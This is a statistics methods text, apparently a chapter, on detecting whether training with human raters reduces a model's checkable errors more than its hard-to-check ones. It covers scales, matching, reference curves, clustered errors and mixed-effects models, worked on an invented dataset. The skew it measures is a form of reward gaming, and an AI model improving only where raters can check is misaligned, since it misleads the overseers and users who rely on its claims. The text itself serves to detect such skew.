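A common borderline result is a clear fall in checkable errors with no detectable change in hard-to-check errors. In theory, rescaling the error rates cannot remove this interaction, because a change of zero stays zero on every scale. But Wagenmakers and colleagues caution that this holds only if the change in hard-to-check errors is exactly zero, which a non-significant test does not establish. An analyst who relies on this pattern should at least give a confidence interval for that change.

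Loftus shows that most interactions can be interpreted if we know only that the curve flattens towards the top. For error rates below 50%, a one-point fall counts for more at low rates than at high ones on both the log and log-odds scales. If hard-to-check claims have the higher error rate at both checkpoints and their rate falls by fewer points, it must also fall less on those two scales. For rates below 50%, a positive difference in differences in points is therefore harder to obtain than a positive result on either of the other scales. In the invented dataset, the difference in differences is +2 points, with an interval that includes zero.

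Three checkpoints and three bands of verifiability make a stronger test possible. Loftus illustrates it with hypothetical numbers, which appear here as error rates:

| | Easy to check | Medium | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Checkpoint 2 | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Checkpoint 3 | 10% | 35% | 55% |

Every rate falls over time, and the bands stay in the same order. Suppose some scale preserves the order of the rates and makes each entry the sum of one number for its checkpoint and one for its band. Since 70% is more than 65%, checkpoint 1 plus medium exceeds checkpoint 2 plus hard. Since 45% is more than 35%, checkpoint 2 plus easy exceeds checkpoint 3 plus medium. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the shared terms shows that checkpoint 1 plus easy exceeds checkpoint 3 plus hard. But the rate for checkpoint 1 easy is 50% and the rate for checkpoint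 3 hard is 55%, so no such scale exists. If the rate for checkpoint 3 hard were 40%, the contradiction would disappear.

This condition is called *double cancellation*, and using it to test checkpoints applies Loftus's argument. The test has two weaknesses. The inequalities have to hold for the true rates, not just the sample rates, and a violation shows that the changes are not parallel but doesn't identify which entry is responsible.

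### Floors, ceilings and very small counts

An error rate cannot fall below zero. If checkable errors start at 2% and hard-to-check errors at 30%, the first rate can fall by at most 2 points and the second by at most 30. As a model approaches perfection, the gap between the two rates must close and the difference in differences approaches −28 points, regardless of what the training rewarded. Wagenmakers and colleagues make the same point about memory. After a long enough delay, people recall almost nothing, so even large initial differences in recall must disappear, and their disappearance doesn't show how fast people forget.

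The opposite happens near the ceiling. If a checkpoint gets 95% of hard-to-check claims wrong, lowering the log-odds of error by 1 reduces the error rate only to 87.5%. That is a proportional fall of 8%, compared with 61% for a class that starts at 10%. The ceiling is lower in multiple-choice tests, because a model that guesses among four options is wrong only 75% of the time. On MMLU, a small model that does little better than guessing has little accuracy to lose when the wording changes, which may partly explain why larger models lost more.

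*Precise Answers to Vague Questions* lists bounded scales with floor and ceiling effects among the situations where an interaction can appear or disappear depending on the scale chosen. Avoiding extreme rates is sensible but not enough. Wagenmakers and colleagues regard floors and ceilings as symptoms of a deeper problem, and they give an example with response times where the conclusion changes far from either limit. The rates of 10% and 60% in the first example are not extreme either.

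When an error rate is close to zero, ratios become very large and depend on a handful of errors. Suppose that checkpoint B in the invented dataset had made 4 checkable errors instead of 80. The ratio of rate ratios would be 40, with a 95% interval from about 15 to 109. With 3 errors it would be 53, and with 5 it would be 32. With no errors, the ratio would be infinite. A common fix is to add a small constant to every count, but the result then depends on the constant. In this case, adding 0.5 gives a ratio of about 320, and 0.1 gives about 1,600.

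In that case, it is more honest to report a bound. If none of 2,000 independent claims is wrong, the true error rate is probably below 3/2,000, or 0.15%, the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval. Using 0.15% in place of zero gives a ratio of at least about 53, ignoring the uncertainty in the other three rates. The analyst can also collect more difficult checkable claims, so that B makes enough errors to count.

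### Choosing and reporting a scale

One remedy is to choose the scale in advance, as White and Elbourne advise, from a stated model of how errors fall as ability rises. The ratio of rate ratios is the right measure if training corrects a random fraction of the gaps in a language model's knowledge. The ratio of odds ratios is the right measure if the log-odds of an error equal the claim's difficulty minus the checkpoint's ability, as in models long used in educational testing.

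Choosing a model in advance does not guarantee that it is the right one. In the example with 10% and 60%, an analyst who had committed to the second model would correctly find no skew, while one who had committed to the first would report a ratio of 1.51. Wagenmakers and colleagues doubt that psychology has a single proper scale, since every process that a model describes depends on a further process underneath. They also argue that statistical convenience, such as log-odds giving parallel lines, does not rule out other plausible scales. For checkpoints, the ratio of rate ratios remains a reasonable default when both rates start low, because the limit (1 − a)/(1 − b) is then close to 1. When the hard-to-check rate is 60%, this measure needs support from other evidence.

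Even the correct model can mislead if the analyst applies it to whole classes. Suppose half of the hard-to-check claims have an error rate of 30% and the other half 90%, which again averages 60%. If the log-odds of every claim fall by 1, the two rates become 13.6% and 76.8%. Their average is 45.2%, compared with 35.6% if every hard-to-check claim had started at 60%. Comparing 45.2% with the checkable rate of 3.9% gives a ratio of odds ratios of 1.50, although every claim improved equally in log-odds. An analyst using the odds scale therefore has to account for differences in difficulty within each class.

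It also helps to report results on every scale. *Recommendations for presenting analyses of effect modification and interaction* (Knol and VanderWeele, 2012) provides template tables for showing interactions on both the additive and the multiplicative scale. Such reporting has been rare. In their tutorial, VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 studies in leading epidemiological journals, of which 61% assessed interaction in some form but only one gave an additive measure. They also warn against giving each group's change only relative to its own starting point, because this hides how high the rates still are.

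For the hypothetical improvement, a full report would give all three measures (1, 1.51 and −18.4 points) and the counts. The report would be accurate but would not settle whether training favoured one class. Such a report is more informative when the measures agree, as in the invented dataset, where all three point towards hard-to-check claims. Wagenmakers and colleagues accept agreement across several plausible scales as a reason for more confidence.

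### Matching checkpoints on overall error

Psychologists sometimes avoid the problem by *matching*. To compare forgetting in older and younger people, Wagenmakers and colleagues suggest first finding the study time each person needs to recall half a list after an hour. Everyone then starts from the same level, and the experimenter varies only the delay.

The equivalent for checkpoints is to compare B with a checkpoint that had no reward from raters but has the same overall error rate. Suppose B has invented error rates of 4% on checkable claims and 16% on hard-to-check ones, and its match has rates of 6% and 14%. Both have an overall rate of 10%, since the two classes contain equally many claims. With equal overall rates and the same mix of claims, one class can only be worse if the other is better, so any differences between matched checkpoints must run in opposite directions in the two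 classes. This is the only pattern that every monotone scale preserves. If B writes a different mix of claims, the analyst should calculate both overall rates with the same fixed weights for the two classes.

Matching gives the right answer for the uniform improvement, where B's error rates are 3.9% and 35.6%. If training without raters also lowers the log-odds of error equally in both classes, a checkpoint trained that way with the same overall error rate as B will have the same two rates. The comparison will then show no skew on any scale, so the analyst doesn't need to know that log-odds was the right one.

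In real evaluations, models sometimes happen to have similar baseline scores. In the study of unusual text fragments, models of different sizes all scored 44 to 45 on a multilingual mathematics test with normal text. On altered text, the model with 4 billion parameters lost 21.09% of its score, while the one with 14 billion lost 16.21%. Because their baseline scores were nearly the same, the larger model also lost less in points and in log-odds.

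The main objection to matching is that it can select checkpoints that differ in other ways. To reach B's overall error rate without ratings, a model may need to be larger, train for much longer or learn from different data, and any of these could change where it makes errors. An analyst who searches many checkpoints for one that scores exactly 10% will also tend to find one whose measured rate is higher or lower than its true rate by chance, so the match will be worse on new prompts.

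The analyst can solve the second problem by choosing the match on one half of the prompts and comparing errors on the other half. To address the first, the analyst can restrict the search to checkpoints with the same pretraining data, preferably from runs that branch off from A. Using several matches, some slightly better and some slightly worse than B, also shows whether the result depends on any one of them. If no comparable checkpoint comes close to B's overall rate, the analyst can't answer the question by matching. The analyst can also check whether model size and length of training affect how the two error rates relate to each other. If they don't, the objection is much weaker.

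### A reference curve

Instead of one matched checkpoint, the analyst can use a series of checkpoints trained without rater reward. The analyst plots each checkpoint's hard-to-check error rate against its checkable error rate and fits a curve to show how the two rates normally fall together. The test is whether B lies above that curve.

The idea comes from research on image classifiers. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared models' accuracy on images like their training data with their accuracy on images from a different source. The researchers trained more than 3,000 models and transformed both accuracies with the probit function, which stretches values near 0% and 100% much as log-odds do. For many pairs of datasets, the models then fell almost exactly on a straight line. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variance for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images,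 and a later imitation of it. Networks tested after every pass through the training data moved along the line, and changing the model's size or the amount of training data also moved models along it.

None of this work concerned verifiability, so using it to detect skew is an application. On log-odds axes, the analyst would fit

log-odds(hard-to-check error) = α + β × log-odds(checkable error)

to the reference checkpoints and calculate how far B lies above the line. A uniform fall in log-odds corresponds to a slope β of 1, so B would lie exactly on the line in the hypothetical example. But the method does not assume any particular slope. If hard-to-check errors normally fall more slowly, β will be below 1 and B will have to exceed that trend.

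The slope may well be below 1 even when raters have no influence. In the experiment by Pang, Ye and colleagues that rewarded agreement with reference answers, the smallest model's log-odds of an error fell by 1.17 on questions with obvious errors and by 0.73 on those with elusive errors, a slope of 0.62. All three measures would show skew here (1.56 for odds, 1.63 for rates and +9.6 points).

Applying this slope to the invented dataset illustrates the test, though a slope from another model and task would not be a valid reference in practice. A line with slope 0.62 through checkpoint A predicts a hard-to-check error rate of 12.0% when the checkable rate is 4%, but B's actual hard-to-check rate is 16%. B's odds of a hard-to-check error are therefore 1.40 times the predicted odds. The ratio of odds ratios is 2.03, so the reference explains about half of the apparent skew on the log scale. With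 a slope of 0.28, B would lie on the line and the reference would explain all of the skew.

The departure is 2.9 standard errors if the only uncertainty comes from the counts at A and B. A proper test must also include the uncertainty in the slope and the scatter of individual reference checkpoints around the line, because B could be an ordinary checkpoint that lies slightly above the line by chance. The reference checkpoints should also cover B's range of error rates, since a line that fits well at 10% may not hold at 4%.

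A usable line does not always exist. On tissue images, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on a new one. On wildlife photographs, models pretrained on a large general image collection followed a different line from models that were not. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), the usual trend broke down when models trained until they fit incorrect labels, and it returned when training stopped early. Reference runs that fit noisy labels may therefore give a misleading curve.

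The choice of reference data can reverse the result. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compares models trained on labelled images from ImageNet with models trained on captioned images from YFCC. The YFCC models appeared to lie above the line when the familiar test set came from ImageNet, but the ImageNet models appeared to lie above it when the test set came from YFCC. An analyst could repeat the test with a second, independently collected set of checkable claims and distrust any departure from the line that changes direction between the two sets.

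*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) examined how a language model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, on one dataset relates to its loss on others. The pretraining data determined the trend, while model size, optimisation settings and even large differences in architecture generally had little effect. This indirectly supports using reference checkpoints of several sizes, provided that they share B's pretraining data, but the study relates losses, not error rates on verified claims. Possible sources of reference checkpoints include further training on example answers and runs with a reward for correct answers, which Wen and colleagues used as a control.

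A reference curve accounts for task difficulty only if difficulty affects the reference runs and the rated run in the same way. A rated run trained mainly on easier tasks could depart from the curve for that reason alone. VanderWeele and Knol give the example of a drug whose effect varies with hair colour. Hair colour may only stand in for a gene, in which case dyeing a patient's hair would not change the drug's effect. Similarly, verifiability may stand in for difficulty, in which case giving raters better tools would not remove the skew.

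## How should several errors in one output be counted?

The standard errors so far treat the 8,000 claims in the invented dataset as independent, but the claims come from only 800 outputs, and errors within an output tend to occur together. This clustering changes the uncertainty of an estimate of skew. The estimate can also change, depending on whether the analyst counts ten errors that follow from one false premise as ten errors or as one.

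### Why errors come in groups

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration. The researchers asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 is not prime and supported this with the false factorisation 13 × 745. When asked separately about the false claims they had made to support wrong answers, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own as false and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Both models nearly always began with "yes" or "no", so the rest of the output had to justify an answer that was often wrong.

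Missing knowledge can produce the same pattern. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) took 111 answers in which further claims followed a wrong fact, replaced that fact with the correct one, and had the models regenerate the rest. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Substituting a different wrong fact lowered the share about as much. When asked for the fact alone, the models gave the correct one in only 2 of the 111 cases. The errors that remained after the correction probably occurred because the models had little knowledge of the subject.

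Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, used tasks such as matrix multiplication, where every part of a long answer has one known correct value. They altered earlier parts of the answer to separate the effect of earlier mistakes from the effect of length. Earlier mistakes led to more mistakes, and the correctness of the whole preceding text mattered more than that of the nearest part. Accuracy also fell as the answer grew longer, but only up to a limit.

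Errors can also be strongly dependent across the turns of a conversation. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which tests models on patients' medical questions, 35% to 44% of replies after a wrong reply were also wrong, 1.9 to 6.1 times the rate after a correct reply. These figures don't distinguish between errors carried forward from earlier replies and errors in conversations that were difficult throughout.

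*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a rough formula for errors carried forward. If each step would fail with probability q after a flawless start, and c measures the effect of earlier errors, step t fails with probability of about

q × (1 + c)^(t − 1)

With q = 5% and c = 0.1, the tenth step would fail 11.8% of the time. The formula is an approximation that nobody has fitted to data. Still, if hard-to-check claims tend to come late in an output, their position may explain part of their error rate, and that part could grow if B writes longer outputs than A. Recording each claim's position lets the analyst check for this.

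### The design effect

Let r be the correlation between the verdicts on two claims from the same output. The variance of the number of errors in m claims is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, and each covariance is r times a variance. Dividing by the variance for independent claims gives the *design effect*:

1 + (m − 1)r

With m = 10 claims per output and r = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. Checkpoint A's 4,000 claims then carry as much information about its overall error rate as 2,105 independent ones. The standard error of that rate grows by a factor of √1.9, from 0.56 to 0.78 percentage points.

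The design effect assumes that all pairs of claims in an output are equally correlated. Miller gives a formula that uses the data directly. If s is 1 for a wrong claim and 0 for a right one, s̄ is the average over all n claims, and SE is the usual standard error, the *clustered standard error* is

√( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different claims i and j from the same group. If claims in a group tend to be wrong together, these products are positive on average and the standard error rises. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, shows that the extra term reduces to the one behind the design effect when all pairs have the same covariance.

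Miller applied the formula to real results from Anthropic's models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM has the same mathematics questions in ten languages. The last column below solves the design effect for r, using the average group size:

| Test | Questions per group | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
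| DROP | 16.4 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| RACE-H | 3.3 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.09 |
| MGSM | 10 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 0.28 |

The implied correlations are approximate, especially for DROP and RACE-H, where groups differ in size. They are also correlations between questions about one passage or in several languages, so they cannot replace an estimate of r for claims within one output. But they show that r = 0.1 is not an extreme assumption.

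### Which dependence matters for skew

Multiplying the variance of a skew estimate by 1.9 would usually be wrong. If a whole output is bad because the model misunderstood the prompt, its checkable and hard-to-check error rates both rise, and comparing the two classes removes much of that shared rise. If the errors instead cluster in one class within an output, nothing in the other class offsets them. For example, a model that invents a source may also invent its author, date and contents, all of which are hard to check.

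With k claims per class in each output, and equal variances in the two classes, the design effect for the difference between a checkpoint's two error rates is

1 + (k − 1)r₁ − k·r₂

where r₁ is the correlation between claims of the same class and r₂ the correlation between claims of different classes. If both are 0.1 and k is 5, the result is 0.9, so the difference is slightly more precise than with independent claims. If r₂ is zero, it is 1.4.

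The same reasoning applies to the ratio of rate ratios in the invented dataset, which is 2.0. The correlations below are assumptions, since the table of counts does not contain them:

| Pattern of dependence | r₁ | r₂ | Standard error (log scale) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent claims | 0 | 0 | 0.145 | 4.8 |
| Whole outputs tend to be bad | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.145 | 4.8 |
| Errors cluster within a class | 0.1 | 0 | 0.172 | 4.0 |
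| Errors cluster strongly within a class | 0.3 | 0 | 0.216 | 3.2 |

Applying the same correction of 1.9 to every row would give a standard error of 0.200, which is too large for the second row and too small for the last. The evidence of skew remains good in every row, but a weaker result might no longer be significant.

Using the same prompts for both checkpoints also helps. If a prompt on an obscure subject leads both A and B to make more hard-to-check errors, comparing A with B on that prompt removes part of its effect. In Mandujano Reyes's study of six models that answered the same 1,497 multiple-choice questions, accounting for the difficulty of each question reduced the standard error of a difference between two models from 1.57 to 1.30 points.

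### Calculating uncertainty by prompt

An analyst doesn't have to estimate r₁ and r₂ separately. For each prompt and each of the four combinations of checkpoint and class, take the number of errors, subtract the number expected from that combination's overall error rate, and divide by its total number of errors. Call the four results a₁ and a₂ for A's checkable and hard-to-check claims, and b₁ and b₂ for B's. The prompt's contribution to the log of the ratio of rate ratios is then

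u = b₂ − a₂ − b₁ + a₁

and the standard error is the square root of the sum of u² over all prompts. Squaring each prompt's total automatically includes every correlation between its claims, as in the formula Miller gives for comparing two models on grouped questions. If B gets four of a prompt's five hard-to-check claims wrong where 0.8 errors were expected, b₂ is 3.2/320, or 0.01.

The analyst can check the result by *bootstrapping*. This means drawing 400 prompts at random from the original 400, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. Each drawn prompt is kept with both its outputs and all their claims. The analyst calculates the ratio of rate ratios for this dataset and repeats the procedure a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for simple averages but allows it for more complicated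 estimates, and a ratio built from four error rates is arguably complicated enough.

Drawing individual claims would break up the groups and restore the false assumption of independence. Permutation tests likewise have to shuffle whole outputs. Outputs from the same prompt stay together, and if several prompts concern the same document, the document becomes the unit to draw. These methods need a reasonable number of units. *Estimating Marginal Odds Ratios for Cluster Randomized Trials* reports simulations of medical trials with 10 to 20 groups in which one method based on group-level summaries gave 95% intervals that contained the true value only about 92% to 93% of the time.

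Count models have their own corrections. The Poisson model assumes that the variance of a count equals its mean, but clustered errors make the variance larger, which statisticians call *overdispersion*. A quasi-Poisson model estimates a factor φ by which the variance exceeds the mean and multiplies every standard error by √φ. A negative binomial model gives a count with mean μ the variance μ + αμ² and estimates α. Since an output can't contain more errors than claims, a beta-binomial model is often more suitable. For n claims with error rate e, its variance is

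n·e(1 − e) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

which contains the design effect again. With A's hard-to-check rate of 20%, five claims per output and r = 0.3, the variance is 1.76, compared with 0.8 for independent claims. These models account for clustering within each count, but they still treat an output's checkable and hard-to-check counts as independent of each other. Unless the model also contains a random effect for the output, the analyst should calculate standard errors by prompt here too.

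### Pooled and per-output averages

Suppose one output contains ten hard-to-check errors and nine others contain one checkable error each. Pooling all 19 errors gives a hard-to-check share of 10/19, or 52.6%. Averaging the share across outputs gives 10%, because it is 100% in one output and zero in the other nine. Both figures are correct. A randomly chosen error has a 52.6% chance of being hard to check, but nine of the ten outputs contain no hard-to-check errors.

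Medical researchers face the same choice in trials that assign whole hospitals or schools to a treatment. In a hypothetical example from *CRT-Estimands Framework* (Kahan, Bretz and colleagues, 2026), the treatment effect is 5 in two groups of 10 people and 1 in two groups of 100. The effect averages 1.4 across people and 3 across groups. The paper's consensus guidance is that researchers should state which average they intend to estimate.

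The two averages can differ when group size is *informative*, meaning that the outcome or the treatment effect depends on the number of members. *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size* (Seaman, Pavlou and Copas, 2014) describes a toxicology experiment on pregnant animals. The most susceptible mothers may have smaller litters and a higher proportion of pups with birth defects. Counting every pup equally would then give those mothers less weight.

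A similar problem arises if error-prone outputs contain more claims. Suppose each of A's outputs contains ten hard-to-check claims, and 20% of them are wrong. Half of B's outputs contain two such claims, with 10% wrong, and the other half contain 18, with 22% wrong. B's pooled error rate is 20.8%, slightly worse than A's, but its average rate per output is clearly better, at 16%. In the invented dataset, pooling and averaging per output give the same error rates because every output contains five claims of each class, but they can still give different shares because the number of errors varies.

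Hoffman, Sen and Weinberg (2001), in *Within-cluster resampling*, proposed estimating the average per group by drawing one member from each group, analysing the resulting sample as independent data, and averaging the results over many draws. Weighting each member by 1/N, where N is the size of its group, gives the same answer in large samples with less computation. Pavlou, Seaman and Copas (2013), in *An Examination of a Method for Marginal Inference*, say that the weighted result applies to typical members and the unweighted result to all members.

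A third weighting may be more useful for measuring skew. Suppose each output on an obscure topic contains eight hard-to-check claims and two checkable ones, while each output on a familiar topic contains two hard-to-check claims and eight checkable ones. At checkpoint A, 30% of claims in both classes are wrong on obscure topics and 5% on familiar ones. Checkpoint B halves the error rate on familiar topics only. If there are equal numbers of outputs on obscure and familiar topics, the pooled error rate falls from 25% to 24.5% for hard-to-check claims and from 10% to 8% for checkable ones. The ratio of rate ratios is 1.23, even though the two classes have equal error rates within every output.

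Seaman and colleagues describe a remedy that weights each member by the inverse of the number of members of the same type in its group. Here, a claim's weight would be 1 over the number of claims of its class in that output. Both classes then have an error rate of 17.5% at A and 16.25% at B, and the ratio is 1. The method requires every output to contain at least one claim of each class.

Weighting by 1/N reduces precision when group size doesn't matter. If half the groups have one member and half have four, and all members are independent, the weighted average is only 64% as efficient as the unweighted one. The choice of average can also change whether a result is statistically significant. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* reanalyses a trial in which the odds ratio was 1.65 when averaged over participants (p = 0.04) and 1.38 when averaged over groups (p = 0.17). *Informative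 cluster size in cluster-randomised trials* reports that two standard methods, mixed-effects models and regressions that assume equal correlation within groups, can be biased for either average.

The pooled error rate measures how reliable B's claims are, and the per-output rate measures what a user finds in one typical output. The per-output average of the share leaves out outputs without errors, because they have no share. If B has more flawless outputs than A, the two checkpoints' averages cover different sets of prompts, which is another reason to test for skew with error rates. Any large gap between the pooled and weighted results deserves investigation.

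### Counting only the first error

Recording only the first error in each output appears to avoid dependence, but it can discard most of the errors. Some datasets mark only the first error, so no other count is possible. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five sets of expert-checked solutions. For deliberately flawed answers to difficult science questions, it records only the step with the first error. For another set, experts reviewed every sentence of 452 arguments. The 192 arguments about Lojban, a constructed language, contain 1,102 flawed sentences, so keeping only the first from each argument would discard at least 910 of them (about 83%).

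Counting only the first error in each output can distort the comparison between checkpoints. Suppose a checkable step comes before a hard-to-check step, and errors in the two steps are independent. From checkpoint A to checkpoint B, the first step's error rate falls from 30% to 10%, while the second step's stays at 20%. The second step can contain the first error only if the first step is right, so its first-error rate rises from 0.7 × 20% = 14% to 0.9 × 20% = 18%, even though its error rate is unchanged.

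The skew in this example is real, with a ratio of rate ratios of 3.0, but first-error counting inflates the ratio to 3.9. It multiplies the true ratio by the new proportion of correct first steps divided by the old one, here 0.9/0.7 = 1.29. If both error rates had fallen by two thirds, the true ratio would be 1, but first-error counting would give 1.29. If the hard-to-check step had come first, the same improvement would have biased the ratio downward.

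The analyst can fix most of this by dividing by the number of outputs that reached the second step without an error. The rate is then 14/70 = 20% for A and 18/90 = 20% for B. Survival analysis calculates death rates the same way, dividing by the number of people still alive at the start of each period.

However, this correction fails if some prompts are harder than others at both steps. Suppose that half the prompts are easy and half are hard. At A, the first step fails on 10% of easy prompts and 50% of hard ones, and B cuts both rates by two thirds. The second step fails on 10% of easy prompts and 30% of hard ones at both checkpoints. The corrected rate for the second step still rises from 17.1% at A to 19.3% at B, because hard prompts make up a larger share of the outputs that get through B's first step. Labelling every claim avoids the problem. If only first errors are available, the analyst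 should compare outputs that have the same order of steps and similar difficulty.

### Merging errors with a common root

A less drastic approach labels every claim but combines errors that follow from the same mistake. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) does this for AI systems that search for information and write reports. It links a later error to an earlier one if the later error appears to depend on it, then traces the links back to the original mistakes. In the Google and OpenAI systems, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the work.

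Merging can change the estimate of skew considerably. Suppose 150 of A's 400 hard-to-check errors in the invented dataset followed from its 200 checkable errors, and 60 of B's 320 followed from its 80. At both checkpoints, each checkable error led to an average of 0.75 hard-to-check errors. Excluding these errors leaves A with 250 hard-to-check errors and B with 260. The analyst should also remove the dependent claims from the denominators, since a claim built on a false premise had no fair chance of being right. The hard-to-check rates are then 250/1,850 = 13.5% and 260/1,940 = 13.4%, and the ratio of rate ratios rises from 2.0 to 2.5. Almost all of B's improvement on hard-to-check claims came from making fewer checkable errors that led to others.

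The figure of 2.5 separates new mistakes from their consequences, so it suits a study of what training changed. The unmerged count better describes the risk to someone who relies on B's outputs.

The main difficulty is deciding which errors depend on others. After Sadi and colleagues corrected an answer, it often went wrong again later, so assigning every later error to the first one would merge too many. Reviewers may also recognise dependence more easily in checkable claims and merge more errors there, which would create a difference between the classes. They should therefore apply a written rule without knowing which checkpoint produced the output, and the analyst should report the result with and without merging.

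## How does a mixed-effects model test for the shift?

Calculating uncertainty by prompt corrects the standard error of the estimated skew but doesn't change the estimate. A *mixed-effects model* accounts for the grouping of claims when estimating the skew. It combines *fixed effects*, coefficients that apply to the whole dataset, with *random effects*, which allow each prompt or output to deviate from them. It can also handle several checkpoints at once, but it relies on more assumptions.

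### The four coefficients

Without random effects, the logistic model for two checkpoints is

log-odds(wrong) = β₀ + β₁·B + β₂·H + β₃·(B × H)

with B and H equal to 0 or 1 as in the count model. In the invented dataset, β₀ is −2.20, the log-odds that a checkable claim from A is wrong. The coefficient β₁ is −0.98, the change in that figure from A to B. At A, hard-to-check claims have log-odds 0.81 higher than checkable ones, which is β₂. The last coefficient, β₃, is what remains to be added for hard-to-check claims from B. It is 0.71, the logarithm of the ratio of odds ratios, 2.03. The four numbers add up to −1.66, which corresponds to B's error rate of 16%.

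The null hypothesis is that β₃ is zero. The analyst can divide the estimate by its standard error, which gives a z of 4.4 if all claims are independent. The analyst can also use a *likelihood-ratio test*, which fits the model with and without β₃ and doubles the difference in log-likelihood, a measure of fit. If the null hypothesis is true, this doubled difference exceeds 3.84 in about 5% of studies.

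In the count model with an offset, β₃ is instead log 2 (0.69), and choosing between the two models means choosing a scale.

Uryu (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information*, asked five language models about 21,955 species and modelled the log-odds of a correct answer, with a random effect for species. The analysis included an interaction between language model and task where relevant. Replacing the language model with the checkpoint and the task with the class of claim gives the equation above. Mean accuracy was 94.9% for biological classification and 27.2% for conservation status, so any such interaction would depend heavily on whether it is measured in log-odds or percentage points.

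### Random effects for prompts, outputs and slots

Adding random effects for prompts gives

log-odds(wrong) = (β₀ + p₀) + (β₁ + p₁)·B + (β₂ + p₂)·H + (β₃ + p₃)·(B × H)

Each prompt has its own values of p₀ to p₃. The model assumes that these come from normal distributions with mean zero and estimates their variances and correlations. The *random intercept* p₀ allows for some prompts being harder than others. The other three terms are *random slopes*: B may improve more on some prompts (p₁), hard-to-check claims may be especially error-prone on some (p₂), and the skew itself may vary between prompts (p₃).

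A model with only p₀ is usually too simple to test for skew. It raises or lowers the log-odds of all claims under a prompt together, so it can't represent errors that cluster within one class. Suppose the verdicts on two claims in one output have a correlation of 0.3 if the claims belong to the same class and zero otherwise. The standard error of β₃ in the invented dataset should then be about 0.24, but the model with only p₀ would give roughly 0.16, as if the claims were independent.

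Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, restates the rule that an interaction needs a random slope for a unit if all of the interaction's factors vary within that unit. Every prompt has answers from both checkpoints and claims of both classes, so prompts need the interaction slope p₃. Each output comes from a single checkpoint, so outputs can't have a slope for the interaction. But outputs can still differ in how much higher the error rate is for hard-to-check claims than for easy-to-check ones. This variation also affects the uncertainty of β₃, so outputs may need a slope for class.

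In the notation of R, a programming language for statistics, the model for free text with one output per prompt and checkpoint is

`wrong ~ B * H + (1 + B * H | prompt)`

Here `B * H` stands for both variables and their interaction, and the brackets contain the random effects. A separate random effect for outputs would be redundant, because p₀ already shifts A's only output for the prompt and p₀ + p₁ shifts B's. *DEPART* (2026), which compares seven language models across 54 languages and about 18 benchmarks, similarly leaves out a three-way random effect because one observation per combination is not enough to separate that effect from noise.

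If each checkpoint answers each prompt several times, the analyst adds the term `(1 + H | output)` to separate variation between repeated answers from variation between prompts. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) similarly separates the noise of a single execution from real differences between tasks for AI agents.

Fixed-slot tasks need two more terms:

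`wrong ~ B * H + (1 + B * H | prompt) + (1 + B | slot) + (1 | prompt:slot)`

The term `prompt:slot` identifies one location in one prompt, such as the third field of form 17, that both checkpoints have to fill. It accounts for differences in difficulty within a class, which can otherwise make a uniform improvement look like skew on the odds scale. The model can't include such a term for free text, because A's claims rarely reappear in B's output.

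The slot is a *crossed* factor because the same slots recur under every prompt. Its slope matters because a test of skew compares one set of slots with another. Suppose each invented output had the same five checkable and five hard-to-check slots, and the change from A to B varied between slots with a standard deviation of 0.3 in log-odds. The variance of β₃ would grow by 0.3²/5 for each class, which would raise its standard error from 0.16 to 0.25 and lower z to 2.9. More prompts would not remove this added uncertainty. An analyst who only wants conclusions about these ten slots can leave the slope out. Types of claim in free text, such as dates or citations, raise the same issue if each class contains only a few types.

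### How many random effects to include

The prompt part of these models contains four variances and six correlations. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, argue that an analyst testing a hypothesis should use the maximal model, which includes every random effect that the design justifies. They supported this with simulated experiments that, according to *Specifying the Random Effect Structure in Linear Mixed Effect Models*, varied the number of test items, whether each item appeared under both treatments, and whether the treatment had an effect. The maximal models performed well in both false-positive rate and power. Leaving out a slope that really varies makes a model underestimate uncertainty and report too many effects.

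Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) show in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* that the maximal model can reduce statistical power. They simulated 50 people who each responded to 20 items under two conditions. In the first simulation, the effect of the condition did not vary between people or items, so the maximal model's random slopes were unnecessary. The maximal model detected a true effect in 36.4% of simulated experiments, compared with 45.5% for a model with only random intercepts. Its false-positive rate was 3.0%, below the intended 5%, while the simpler model's was 5.1%.

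Matuschek and colleagues then let the slopes vary by different amounts and used likelihood-ratio tests to decide which random effects to keep. When the variation was small, the selected models had more power than the maximal model, and their false-positive rate was not much above the maximal model's highest rate. Barr and colleagues distrust such selection because an analyst might choose which terms to remove based on the main effect's p-value. Matuschek and colleagues answer that analysts should look for the simplest model that could have generated the data, and they ask researchers to publish their data and code.

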